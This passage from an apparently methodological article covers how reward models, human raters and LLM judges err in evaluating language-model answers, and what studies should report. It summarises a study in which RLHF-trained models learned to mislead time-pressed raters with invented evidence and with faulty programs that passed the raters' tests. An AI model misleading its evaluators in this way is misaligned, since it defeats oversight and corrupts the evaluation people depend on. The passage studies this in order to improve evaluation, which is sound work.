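| LLM judge with a rubric | Makes the criteria visible | Errors in the choice and weighting of the criteria |

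A checker is the best choice where one exists, as with programs that either run or fail, and it can also reveal errors in human ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote programs, which unit tests checked. Raters had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

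After training, raters' acceptance of the models' answers rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the reading task, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 points on programs, but the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, raters' acceptance of the wrong answer rose by about 24 points for reading and 18 for programs. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests.

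If a study used these ratings to correct its reward scores, it would report an improvement that had not happened. The correction makes the scores match the ratings, so any error in the ratings carries over into the corrected scores. The time limits probably made the raters less accurate than careful readers. On the reading task, they were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time even before training, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But raters in ordinary evaluations also work quickly and may have less reason to be careful.

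Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined what affects a single overall rating. One group of crowd workers rated news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and another marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, far more than factual errors or misstatements of the source did.

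Asking raters separate questions helped only partly. When the researchers showed raters an answer to a different prompt, the raters correctly marked it as irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, although its facts were no worse. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and found that crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though better answers may also sound more assertive. Comparing reward scores with crowd ratings could therefore fail to reveal a reward model's bias toward confident answers, because the raters share it.

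Pairwise choices have these problems too. *First Tragedy, then Parse (2023)*, which draws lessons from the history of machine translation, notes that human rankings of pairs often don't produce a consistent order. Human ratings are more trustworthy when raters have more time, access to sources and relevant expertise, and a study should describe all three.

### LLM judges and rubrics

LLM judges are cheap enough to run on every answer, but they may prefer text that resembles their own. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from each of a selection of academic papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write replacements of similar length. The same two models then compared each original with its replacement, in both orders, and preferred the model-written section in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When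 GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for each section, the model-written version scored higher every time.

The rubrics were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section that summarised the whole paper scored well and human authors lost points for leaving out unnecessary details. The researchers therefore had a language model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the human sections scored higher. On held-out papers, the average score of the human sections went from 4.2 below the model's to 2.76 above it. The revised rubrics rewarded choosing what to include, being concise and keeping to the section's purpose.

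The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller language model, with rubrics of this kind. In a blind test, they preferred the trained model's version to the original model's by 16 to 2 for sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 for story continuations. The researchers were the only judges and the samples are small, but the margins are too large to be chance.

The evidence that the first judges were wrong is less direct, because it assumes that the published sections were better than the replacements. No independent readers compared the two. The revised rubrics depend on the same assumption, since the method selects rubrics that favour human text. They could partly reward signs of human authorship, although the instructions asked for differences in real quality. The held-out set also contained only five papers. A good rubric was not enough on its own, since Qwen3.5-27B still scored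 model-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones when it judged with the revised rubrics. A study that revises its rubrics this way needs readers to compare answers that the old and new rubrics rank differently.

Evaluators who choose criteria must also decide how much each should count. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. The study excluded two judges that often changed their answers with the order of presentation. When the remaining judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. Much of their disagreement came from the weight they gave each attribute. Seven people showed the same pattern on 23 selected pairs. However, when the LLM judges chose different winners, they agreed on only 64.2 per cent of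 the comparisons of factual accuracy, where agreement matters most.

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to reference labels. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 per cent, and most of the benefit on the three datasets tested came from the first 128 to 256 labels. A researcher with a few hundred human comparisons could likewise set the weights openly instead of leaving them to the judge, and should then check the result against different labels.

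### What a study should report

A study that relies on reward scores can make most of the likely errors visible by reporting a few further items.

| What to report | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The reward model's exact version, base model and preference data, and any part it played in training or selection | Scores inflated by optimisation, selection or shared training data |
| Sampling settings and the treatment of empty or truncated answers | Differences caused by sampling or by unequal sets of answers |
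| Score differences on the same prompts, with intervals clustered by prompt | Chance differences that look reliable |
| The win rate beside the mean | A result that depends on a few extreme scores |
| Answer lengths, and the estimated lead at equal length | Gains from padding |
| A second evaluator with different preference data | Errors peculiar to the first reward model |
| Human ratings of each model's answers, including unusual ones | Errors that automatic scorers share, and underrating of rare answers |

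Clustering matters when each prompt has several completions, because these are not independent tests. Suppose that a study has 200 prompts with ten completions from each model. The average lead of model B varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and the lead in individual pairs of completions varies around that average with a standard deviation of 2. Treating the 2,000 differences as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{5/2000}=0.05$. Averaging the ten differences for each prompt first gives the right answer,

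$$\sqrt{\frac{1+4/10}{200}}\approx0.084.$$

A lead of 0.12 would look significant by the first calculation but not by the second. Even with unlimited completions per prompt, the standard error would fall only to 0.071, so adding prompts usually helps more. A bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data, should also resample whole prompts.

The second evaluator is useful mainly when its scores conflict with the first's. If the first reward model scores B's answers higher and the second scores A's higher, the researcher should read the answers on which the score differences conflict most and also have people rate a random sample. Agreement is weaker evidence because the two reward models may share errors. A study should report both scores instead of their average.

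A random sample of 200 ratings may contain very few unusual answers. If these make up 10 per cent of a model's output, the sample will have about 20, and the correction for them will have a standard error of 0.34 when the residual standard deviation is 1.5. Rating 100 unusual and 100 common answers lowers that figure to 0.15. The researcher then has to weight each group by its real share of the output. Suppose that people rate unusual answers 1.0 above their scores and common ones 0.6 below. The correct overall adjustment is

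$$0.1\times1.0+0.9\times(-0.6)=-0.44,$$

whereas an unweighted average of the 200 ratings would give +0.2 and move the estimate in the wrong direction. The shares have to come from each model's own output, because a more diverse model gives more of the unusual answers. If 30 per cent of its answers are unusual, the same residuals give an adjustment of −0.12, so its mean score needs a smaller reduction.

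Publishing the completions with their scores and ratings lets other researchers apply a later reward model or a different correction to the same completions. It also lets them look for faults missing from lists of known biases, such as a pattern that one model learned during training.
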